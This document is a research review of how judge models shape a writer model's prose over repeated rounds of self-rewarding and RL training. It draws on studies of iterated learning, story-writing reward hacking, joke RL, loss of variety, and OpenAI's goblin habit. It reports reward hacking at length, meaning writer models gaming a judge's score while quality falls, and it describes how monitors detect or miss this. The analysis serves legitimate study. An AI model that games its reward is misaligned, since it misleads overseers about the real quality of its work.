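For a small preference to grow, each learner has to choose the style it considers most likely. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) summarises the classical analysis, in which chains of Bayesian learners converge to their prior. If the learners start with a 60% preference for one style, such a chain ends up using that style 60% of the time, but a chain whose learners always pick the most likely style ends up using it every time.

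The simplified model roughly reproduces both patterns. With $a = 0$ and $d = 0$, nothing changes. With a positive $a$ and no fixed liking, the threshold is 50%, and whichever style starts in the majority takes over, as Ren and colleagues predict. Their proof doesn't cover a judge that merely likes a minority style, because its test either admits an option or excludes it. In the simplified model, such a judge can raise the style's share from 10% to a majority.

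Ren and colleagues list the ways practical training departs from their assumptions. Their learners all start from the same prior, while self-rewarding training usually continues from the previous round's writer, so the prior changes. Their learners pass on only examples, while a self-judge also passes on verdicts. They suggest counting the verdicts as part of the data, which is reasonable, but their proof doesn't cover it. They did test some of the departures, and found that chains mixing different models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, still amplified shared leanings.

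Most of their experiments passed examples along in the prompt without changing the models' weights. In one, a model saw 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next generation. Models tend to favor common words, and this preference grew over the generations. The share of acronyms that were common words rose from 20% (four of 20) to 93.5%. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that weren't common words, the share was 25%.

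In another experiment relevant to self-judging, GPT-3.5 had to infer which objects switch on a light, and each generation passed its examples to the next. With no checking, the final rule fitted an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average was 7.0 when the model reviewed its own rule in each generation, and 7.7 when an external program did the checking. The model's own review helped a good deal here, but it may not help as much with fiction, which has no right answer to check against.

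In their only experiment that involved training, Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on general requests, with a separate language model ranking the answers for helpfulness in each round. The answers grew much longer than those of a model trained in the conventional way with a reward model. When they told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high, but a stronger version of the instruction reduced helpfulness. This is good evidence that the effect of a judge's preference can build up over rounds. It is weaker evidence about familiarity, because a fixed preference for long answers would produce the same growth, and changing the judge's instructions changes that kind of preference.

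### Starting from the last writer or from the original

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what the reference model does. The researchers gave small open models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone they called bliss, and then trained each generation on the previous one's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait in answers to 12 questions.

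In the DPO experiments, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. No judge read either answer, so the setup assumes a constant preference for the newer model's writing, much like a fixed $d$. When each cycle continued from the last model, optimism and bliss grew over the cycles, and some runs ended at an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. It appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and even then it stopped after the second cycle. The simplified model predicts this pattern, with most of the movement in the first round or two and then a plateau.

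In training without any preference, where models only imitated their predecessors' answers, the traits usually held steady or faded. In a variant that used free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth in the imitation runs tended to disappear when Roe and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed.

This can be reconciled with Ren and colleagues' proof, which needs no judge. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original models didn't favour, and in these runs each cycle started again from the original model. Iterated learning would predict that such a trait fades as the model returns to its original leanings. The acronym experiment, by contrast, amplified a preference for common words that the models already had. The amount of data may also explain why some traits lasted so long. With enough examples, the bliss trait persisted for at least 20 cycles.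 *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) similarly notes that each generation in its experiments passes on 50,000 passages, far more than in typical human studies, which slows the amplification without removing it.

None of these models wrote fiction, but some changes in their prose are relevant to it. As optimism and bliss spread in the DPO runs, the models' range of likely next words at first widened. A trait can therefore become dominant while the wording becomes less predictable, and a measure of variety alone could miss this. The answers stayed fairly coherent, but their sentences became very short. One late answer from a bliss run includes the lines "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." This is close to the "It's not X, it's Y" construction that Paech and colleagues counted in models' stories, though the model may have learned it from the examples used to implant the trait.

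## What happens to stories when training against one judge goes on for long?

When a model trains against the same judge for hundreds of updates, the judge's scores can keep rising after the stories have stopped improving. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of a text's real quality, the judge's biases and random error. On this account, reward hacking happens when training raises the bias part of the score while quality stays level or falls.

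*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that earlier work on reward models found quality rises, peaks and then declines as training continues, and that the same happens on unfamiliar tasks when a judge scores against written criteria. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned that training on human preferences can't run for too long because the model quickly learns to game the reward model (quoted in Willison, *Andrej Karpathy*). Ou and colleagues stopped training after 48 steps, so their gains on story continuations don't show what a longer run would have done.

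### Two hundred updates against a reward model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran a longer experiment on short stories. The writer was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was a fixed reward model that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit readers' choices between stories. At each of 200 steps, the writer produced 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and a variant of GRPO then updated all its weights. Training used 6,400 prompts in total, about half of the 12,414 available, so the writer had little chance to adapt to particular prompts.

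The researchers measured quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a benchmark not used in training. At intervals as training progressed, the writer wrote 96 stories for the benchmark. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored each story on 22 criteria, and the researchers converted the average to a score out of 100. A second run added penalties for bad habits.

| Reward | Benchmark: best checkpoint | Benchmark: average late in training | Benchmark: step 200 | Reward model's score late in training |
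|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score fell 4.1 points from its peak. Some decline is expected, because the highest score among many checkpoints is partly luck. But the average score over steps 150 to 200 was also almost three points below the peak.

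The stories changed more than these scores suggest. Baldo and colleagues gave the writer 971 new prompts and found that, by the end of training, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". They describe this as a collapse to one theme regardless of the prompt. The benchmark could hardly detect this because GLM scored each story separately, and a story set in space can be as good as any other.

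The habit also appeared in the writer's reasoning, the notes it produces before a story. The share of these notes that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% by the end. The reward model never received the notes, but each story depends on the notes before it, so training can reinforce notes that lead to high-scoring stories. Mentioning the forum may have helped the writer produce stories that the forum's readers would vote for, although the study doesn't test this.

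The writer did not judge its own work in this run, and the reward model's preferences came from people, so a self-judge is not necessary for a severe loss of variety. A strong preference isn't necessary either. If "galactic" began in 1% of the stories and ended in 99%, its odds would have had to grow by only about 4.7% per update. GRPO usually enlarges small differences in score by dividing by the standard deviation, but this version doesn't, so that can't be responsible for the loss.

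It is less clear why training favoured this word. Reddit readers may like stories with enormous stakes, so the reward model may have learned to favour the vocabulary that goes with them. The reward model had also learned from readers' choices between stories written by people, but it was now scoring machine-written stories that grew steadily stranger. Fein and colleagues had already found that their reward model was much worse at predicting people's choices when machines had written both stories.

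The same researchers trained a model to reply to counselling clients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a further experiment, the reward model scored up to four replies in a row with the whole conversation in view, so it could have penalized this repetition, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

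Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply avoided the known bad habits, then trained a new writer against the revised model. The benchmark score fell again, and most of the habits behind the decline were new. Which habit takes over may therefore be partly chance, and it is harder to prevent new habits from taking over than to remove a particular one.

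### Penalising habits as they appeared

In the second story-writing run, GLM read 32 recent stories every five steps, two from each of 16 prompts. It could see their scores and which ones had beaten the average for their prompt. Its task was to find flaws that the reward model seemed to be rewarding and to describe each one as a penalty. A smaller Qwen model then checked every new story for these flaws. If a story had $n$ of them, its reward was

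$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5n$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. A story with three flaws lost 1.5 points, slightly more than the late difference between the two runs' reward scores. A penalty lapsed when none of the stories in a step triggered it.

GLM wrote 15 different penalties in 200 steps. Two of them concern length and share a row in this table:

| Step | Habit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but is circular or contradictory |
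| 15 | Garbled text, such as broken phrases and stray foreign characters |
| 25, 30 and 45 | Excessive length, with repeated confrontations or extra epilogues |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a planetary or cosmic scale |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogues that restate the theme |
| 55 | Characters who deliver philosophical lectures |
| 85 | An invented society that stands for one emotional lesson |
| 90 | A line from the prompt that returns as a refrain |
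| 95 | Opponents who change their minds after a short speech |
| 100 | A hero whose idea grows into a worldwide movement |
| 110 | Characters or things whose names change partway through |
| 135 | A twist that turns a guilty act into secret heroism |
| 175 | Invented logs and official documents in the middle of the story |
| 180 | One revelation after another, with no pause between them |

One of GLM's examples of cosmic stakes is a sheep that serves as a "world anchor" and prevents the destruction of a continent. Other penalties cover faults that critics have found in machine fiction generally, especially endings that explain the story's lesson. The list is some evidence that a judge can reward such endings, because GLM had to look for flaws in stories that scored above their group's average. But GLM based each diagnosis on its own reading of a small sample.

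The penalised run ended 5.7 points ahead of the unpenalised run on the benchmark but 1.6 points below its own peak, so the penalties slowed the decline and did not clearly end it. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because GLM both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark. For the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues had models from two other laboratories score the same conversations, and both also favoured the penalised run. They report no such check for the stories, and no human readers compared them. The decline in the unpenalised run is less open to this objection, since GLM had no influence on that training, but it was still measured by only one model.

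### Jokes for an audience of one model

Jokes are short enough for a reader to see what a judge is rewarding. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an unrelated model, as the judge. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. When GPT-4.1 was given a longer instruction that also rewarded originality, Qwen wrote absurd jokes instead. Qwen often added a "bonus joke", and GPT-4.1 rated these additions highly.

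For the next attempt, GPT-4.1 rated only humour but was told to take originality into account. It favoured jokes about people swindled by the devil, so the experimenter resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. A commenter then asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to assess the new winner. Nobody had asked Qwen for absurd jokes in that version, but Claude's description mentions a talking cat, a laser pointer, wizardry, portals to a "Realm of Snacks", mice that form a union and a stray LinkedIn message.

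The wording of the instruction affected the score as much as the choice of judge did. Claude was at first not much stricter than GPT-4.1, giving the winning joke 6 out of 10 although it struggled to explain what the joke meant. When the commenter asked for complete honesty and mentioned that some of the jokes would be bad, Claude lowered its score to 3 and called the joke disjointed.

Two other trials had similar trouble. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, another LessWrong post, the judge also scored how relevant a joke was to its topic, and the jokes filled up with lists of topical details. That run made only five passes through 300 topics, and the reward rose only slightly. *jokegen2-1t-rl* describes a joke-writing version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, trained with Qwen3-8B as the judge. Its developer added a rule against signalling laughter, because otherwise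 the model would learn to put something like "lmao" after everything.

These hobby experiments didn't use panels of readers or count how common each habit became, but they suggest that a model writing stories can exploit the wording of an instruction as well as the judge's underlying taste. The word "relevant" led to lists of details, and "original" led to strings of unrelated surprises.

### What repeated rounds do to variety

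Two studies from 2024 measured variety over several rounds of training. They tested models that are now old on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, but they separate the effects of a flawed judge from the effects of repeated training itself.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family solve school mathematics problems, mark their own answers, and train on the ones they had approved. They measured variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt will almost certainly solve all ten if it gets 64 attempts at each. If training makes it always right on six and always wrong on four, its score on a single attempt doubles to 60%, but it solves only six problems in 64 attempts.

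The real models changed in this direction. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Self-checking also stopped helping much within two or three rounds, when the answers a model approved were hardly more accurate than its answers in general.

Song and colleagues then kept the 7B model as the writer and replaced its self-judge. The writer no longer lost variety when its answers were checked against the true ones, but it still did when the judge was Qwen1.5-72B, a much larger model from the same family. They explain that an imperfect checker approves some wrong answers, and on those problems the writer settles on a wrong answer and stops producing the right one. A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes, but training can still concentrate the writer's output on the answers it wrongly approves.

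Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, got a bleaker result even though they used the true answers throughout. They ran repeated rounds of DPO, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and the two in alternation. To measure variety, they sampled 50 answers per problem from a Mistral model after each round, then counted distinct word sequences, compared the answers' meanings using embeddings, and, for mathematics, counted distinct equations. Variety fell on all three measures, among both correct and incorrect answers.

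The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Pass@k stays high if the model can still reach a correct answer, even if it always does so in the same way. Wu and colleagues measured how many ways of answering survived, and a perfect checker did nothing to preserve them. Their measures are more relevant to fiction, which has no single correct story and whose readers would miss the different ways of telling one. On this evidence, a better judge could keep a model from settling on bad stories but still leave it with a narrow range of good ones.

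Wu and colleagues also took the problems that a model had learned to solve and gave them to its version from before the repeated rounds. With up to 64 attempts, the earlier version solved nearly all of them. Training had mostly made the model choose certain answers more often, and had taught it few new ones. If the same is true of stories, a house style probably starts as something the writer already produced occasionally.

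None of these studies trained a model on its own judgments of fiction for several rounds while measuring the variety of its prose. Ou and colleagues came closest, running three self-rewarding iterations on story prompts, but they measured the results only by GPT-4o's preference.

### Which signs appear first?

Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the judging to study how soon a writer model learns it. The writer, Qwen3-4B, was trained to follow instructions and answer health questions. Qwen3.5-27B, a judge from the same model family, scored each answer against written criteria. A second copy of the judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed one chosen habit. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the bonus began to drive the total.

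They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the habit had passed a threshold. Six of the eight runs reached that point.

| Habit | Task | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio before hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
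| A fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones have a habit, its odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the habit is more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each task, habits with higher ratios took hold sooner. This fits the idea that a habit can spread along with real improvements, but six runs with one small model are too few to establish a rule.

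Once hacking began, most of the habits spread quickly, but the fixed format did not, probably because it was hard to produce. When Qwen3-4B was simply asked to use each habit, it did so 66% of the time for the format and at least 95% of the time for the others. A stock phrase is very easy for a model to produce, so it should spread more like the particular words than like the format.

The damage also extended to writing tasks outside the training. On WritingBench, a general writing benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 before training, 4.1 after health training without a planted bias, and 3.3 when the judge also rewarded self-praise.

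The best available record of how the stories changed is the order in which GLM wrote its penalties. GLM first penalized loss of sense, with circular dialogue at step 10 and garbled text at step 15. It didn't penalize length until step 25, although its instructions had named length as a typical fault to look for. It added a penalty for the cosmic theme at step 40 and most of the penalties for plot formulas after step 80. The earliest faults may have been in the writer's prose before training began, since ten updates is little time to acquire new ones. The later dates are also approximate, because GLM could add at most one penalty every five steps and the existing penalties were already changing what the writer produced.

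The near absence of stock phrases from GLM's list doesn't show that they arrived late. GLM had to write penalties that a judge could apply to a single story, and using the word "galactic" isn't a fault in a single story. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested automatic monitors on their training records. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs, while systems that could compare early answers with late ones detected it in all six. Counting words across many stories at each checkpoint would date the arrival of stock phrases much more reliably than using a judge that reads one story at a time.

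## Has a rewarded style spread through released models?

OpenAI has documented one case in which a reward spread a verbal habit through several of its released models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward that staff had designed to encourage a playful personality. The case concerns chat answers, not fiction. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scores came from a language model or from a reward model trained on human choices, so there is no evidence that the model was judging itself.

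A second case is closer to fiction writing, but the evidence about training is much weaker. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that GPT-5 wrote literary-sounding prose that made no sense. He suspects that OpenAI trained it to write prose that other language models rate highly.

### A reward for playfulness

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word can rise by 175% and still be very rare, for example by going from 4 uses per million answers to 11. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

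Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, placed a hidden instruction before the conversation for the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension and enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

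The instruction explains some of this, but the training had also favoured the creatures. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than for answers that did not.

That percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was. As with the neon sign, a weak but consistent preference could have been enough.

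The audit also doesn't show whether the reward favoured creature words themselves or playful answers, which happened to contain more creatures. Researchers could separate the two by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again. The effect on the model could be much the same either way, since the update would reinforce the word "goblin" along with the rest of the answer.

### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

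OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But it found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without the instruction. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin tripled from 3% to 9%, then at the ratio of 78 to 1, the share of other answers with one would rise from about 0.04% to almost 0.12%. Most users would still rarely see a goblin, despite the increase.

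For a rare word, equal relative increases are roughly equal increases in log-odds. This pattern would fit if training had made the model more likely to mention goblins in general and the Nerdy instruction added a further boost. A model that had learned to mention goblins only in the Nerdy role would have shown no increase elsewhere. If fiction works the same way, a judge that scores only a model's fantasy stories could also change the prose of its love stories.

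OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps, and its investigation offers some evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward for this purpose |
| Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word | Answers with creatures tended to score higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| The word appears more often in the answers the model produces during training | Mentions rose both with and without the Nerdy instruction |
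| Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| The model produces the word even more readily | GPT-5.5 used the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality |

The last step does not necessarily follow from the one before it. A model that imitates a representative sample of its predecessor's answers should use a word about as often as its predecessor did. In imitation experiments by Roe and colleagues, implanted traits usually held steady or faded.

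But imitation can move a habit from one setting to another. Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions. If a new model learned from a representative sample of ChatGPT's answers with the personality instructions removed, it would mention goblins about 2.9 times as often as ChatGPT had outside the Nerdy personality, even if nobody scored the new model's answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether its fine-tuning data kept the instructions, or how many of the examples came from Nerdy conversations.

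It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from this data. OpenAI had started training the model before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly. The search of the data showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics in addition to the two original words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The case suggests that a judge's influence can be hard to identify from a finished model. The examples used in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning could have contained goblins because of a reward used on an earlier model. Even so, someone who compared GPT-5.5 before and after that stage might have traced the goblins to the examples and concluded that no reward was involved. The same caution applies to the measurements of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

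Not every odd style that appears in training reaches users. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* (Belshaw, 2026) discusses Anthropic's observation that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sometimes used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long reinforcement-learning runs, but returned to normal language when they answered people. This second-hand account describes nearly the opposite of the goblin case, where the habit spread into settings that the reward never covered. One possible reason is that answers to people have their own rewards, which would discourage private jargon but might not discourage an occasional harmless mention of goblins.

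### What OpenAI changed

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The drop confirms that the Nerdy instruction had been causing many of these mentions, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the tendency. To prevent it in later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained the words.

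These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added an instruction against them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so outsiders can compare the model's answers with and without it.

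The evidence that a reward caused the habit is unusually good for a commercial model, because OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the answers they applied to and the later training data, while an outsider would have had only the finished answers. But OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. It also combined two remedies, so the disappearance of goblins from its next models wouldn't show whether the reward or the fine-tuning data mattered more.

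The case also doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI points out that, unlike many faults, the goblins caused no sudden drop in a test score. The company first measured them because one researcher had noticed a few and asked about them. A duller habit, such as overusing "shimmered", could spread the same way without prompting anyone to audit the rewards. Creature words would also be harder to study in fiction, where a goblin may belong in the story, just as most of the frogs belonged in ChatGPT's answers.

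The goblin metaphors could, however, help researchers trace how habits pass between laboratories. Most slop markers have no known starting date, but OpenAI first clearly saw this one in November 2025 and has identified a probable source. If other companies' models later used more creature metaphors, especially the same odd group of goblins, raccoons and pigeons, copying from OpenAI's outputs would be a plausible explanation. A rise that began before GPT-5.1 would suggest another cause.

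### GPT's taste for nonsense

In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Heilig conjectured that the company had optimised the model to produce text that other language models would rate highly, even if people found it incoherent. If he is right, GPT-5's fiction would be an example of a released model's prose shifting toward the style a judge rewards.

Heilig has since tested that taste more systematically. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report published in The Star, he started with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding bodily references, technical jargon and a film noir atmosphere. He had GPT models rate each version out of ten for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

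The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. One of the most extreme versions, which contains the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", also received a high rating. The tests covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so the preference persisted over several releases. The work had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it in March 2026, and AFP's article gives no scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

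Every version in the experiment starts from the same simple scene, so much of what changes is the literary vocabulary. This is an advantage over comparing unrelated stories. But the most extreme versions also stop conveying the scene. The judge may be rewarding the noir atmosphere, the rare words or the impression of difficulty, and it may simply be failing to penalise the lack of meaning. A version with the same vocabulary in sentences that make sense would help to separate these possibilities.

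Heilig's result is hard to explain by familiarity alone. Rare words in unusual combinations should be hard for a language model to predict, so a judge that mainly favoured predictable text should give them a lower score. The result looks more like a fixed bias toward certain kinds of language, which could spread even a rare style.

Nonsense also affected how GPT judged arguments. The Star reports that when Heilig added it to an argument GPT was evaluating, it could raise or lower the model's assessment. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that nonsense could short-circuit a model's rational judgment, but he doubted that people were very different. Human ratings of the same sentences would show how unusual GPT's taste is.

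### Did model judges teach GPT-5 to write this way?

The tests measure how finished models judge prose. Heilig's claim about training also depends on whether a judge with similar taste scored GPT-5's writing during development and whether those scores changed the prose. OpenAI has published too little about how it trains models on fiction for outsiders to check either point.

The released version of GPT-5 could not have judged its own outputs during training, although an earlier checkpoint or an older model could have. Its preference for nonsense is therefore indirect evidence about how OpenAI trained it. The preference would be more relevant to GPT-5.1 and later models if OpenAI used GPT-5 to judge them. Heilig told AFP that effects like this could pass through several versions as companies use models to assess one another's work. The preference persists up to GPT-5.4, which fits that account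 but would also fit if all these models had learned from similar text.

GPT-5 could also have learned both its dense imagery and its preference for such imagery from its training text, without either affecting the other. OpenAI's goblin investigation avoided this problem by comparing the rewards the model received. Heilig could only test the trained model's preferences.

He does suspect that someone at OpenAI noticed his work and modified GPT to recognise his test phrases. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT's responses described some of the phrases as a "literary experiment". The model might also have encountered his published examples in its training data or through a web search. In either case, new tests need new phrases, because a model that recognises a sentence as part of an experiment may judge it differently from an unfamiliar one.

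Measurements of GPT-5's stories offer a limited check on the conjecture. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models from two companies on 20 story premises, using Llama 3.1 70B to measure how predictable their stories were. GPT-5's stories had an average perplexity of 16.3 (a surprise score of about 2.79), compared with 9.5 (about 2.25) for GPT-4o's. GPT-5's sentences were also 6.5 words shorter on average.

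If the model had learned to please a judge that simply prefers predictable prose, the change would have gone in the opposite direction. The result is consistent with a judge that likes strange imagery, but also with many other changes, including better writing. This measurement also used Llama, and stories that are hard for Llama to predict may be quite predictable to GPT-5.

The same shift appears outside OpenAI. Stories by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a perplexity of 8.9, compared with 5.1 for its V3. Across the two companies, the reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs. The particular judges OpenAI used may therefore have little to do with why GPT-5's prose became harder to predict.

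## Does self-preference drive the drift or only accompany it?

Self-preference can't change a writer's style just by raising all its scores equally, because self-rewarding training compares a writer's stories only with one another. If a self-judge adds a point to every story, scores of 8, 6, 5 and 1 become 9, 7, 6 and 2, but the group's mean also rises by a point, so the advantages under GRPO stay the same. The winner and loser used for DPO don't change either. The bias matters only if it raises some stories' scores more than others, most likely those closest to the model's usual style.

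If self-preference drives the drift, a model's style must drift further when it is trained on its own judgments than when it is trained on those of an equally competent, unrelated model. The judge's preferences must also change along with the writer's style. If they stayed fixed, a self-judge would act like an outside judge with fixed preferences, and common habits would not spread faster as they became more familiar to the judge. Self-preference might instead only accompany the drift, because the same training produced both the model's style and its preferences.

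### Does a judge's taste follow its writing?

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of open 7-billion-parameter models. For OLMo-2, they used the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and finally after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For Zephyr, they used the base model, Mistral-7B, and the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Every version wrote very short stories and also served as a judge. Each judge read only the other family's stories, and no writer was trained on the verdicts.

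Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a story about the last phone call ever made. Eleven outputs were empty, leaving 1,389 stories.

To measure how predictable a story is, the researchers fed it to another language model, the reader, one token at a time. For a story $y$ of $n$ tokens, written in response to a prompt $x$, the surprise score is

$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

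where $P$ is the probability that the reader gave to the token that actually came next. If a reader gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is about 1.54. The reader sees the prompt first because the opening tokens of a text are hard to predict without it, which makes short texts look more surprising than they are. Before Nik Khah and Bahreini made this correction, an output that consisted of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2.

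An unrelated base model, used as a reader, shows whether the stories became more predictable in general. Comparing a family's final model with its base model shows whether training made the stories more familiar to that family.

| Version that wrote the stories | Surprise score from an unrelated base model | Family's final model minus its base model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 |
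| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower than base | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 7.0% lower than base | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower than base | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% lower than base | −0.139 |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 24.0% lower than base | −0.325 |

The typical probability that the unrelated reader model assigned to a token in Zephyr's stories rose from about 12% to 21%, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. But the DPO stories were even more predictable to each family's own final model. Some of this reflects a general chatbot style, since the same stories were often predictable to the other family's trained model too. Subtracting the other family's scores left about two-thirds of the change across OLMo-2's versions and a little under half of the change across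 Zephyr's. The figures for the base and final versions are somewhat exaggerated because those versions also served as readers, and a model predicts its own text easily.

A judge from the same family would therefore find its family's later stories especially familiar. Whether it would also reward them for this is a separate question. Nik Khah and Bahreini approached it by showing each version 200 pairs of stories and recording the probability that it would choose each one, averaged over both display orders. They then fitted the equation

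$$p = m + b\,\Delta S + c\,\Delta \ell$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing a story, $\Delta S$ is how much more surprising it is than its rival, $\Delta \ell$ is the difference in the logarithm of their lengths, and $m$ is a constant. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers predictable stories. If $b$ is −0.06 and the stories differ by 0.4 in surprise, the more predictable one gains 2.4 percentage points.

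These slopes would mean little if the judge couldn't recognise a story, so the researchers tested judges on pairs of intact stories and copies with the words in random order. To pass, a judge had to choose the intact story in at least 80% of pairs.

| Judge | Slope $b$ when asked which is "better" | Intact story chosen as "better" | Intact story chosen as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
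| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

No trained judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point. If the judges' preferences had followed the writers' style, the slopes would have become clearly more negative with training. OLMo-2's slope moved by only 0.012 between the base and final versions, or about half a percentage point on an average pair, and Zephyr's moved in the opposite direction.

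With only ten prompts, the estimates are imprecise. The researchers calculated, after seeing the results, that the true growth could be as large as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the widest pairs. A strong new preference for predictability is therefore unlikely, but the study doesn't rule out a slight one that could build up over many updates.

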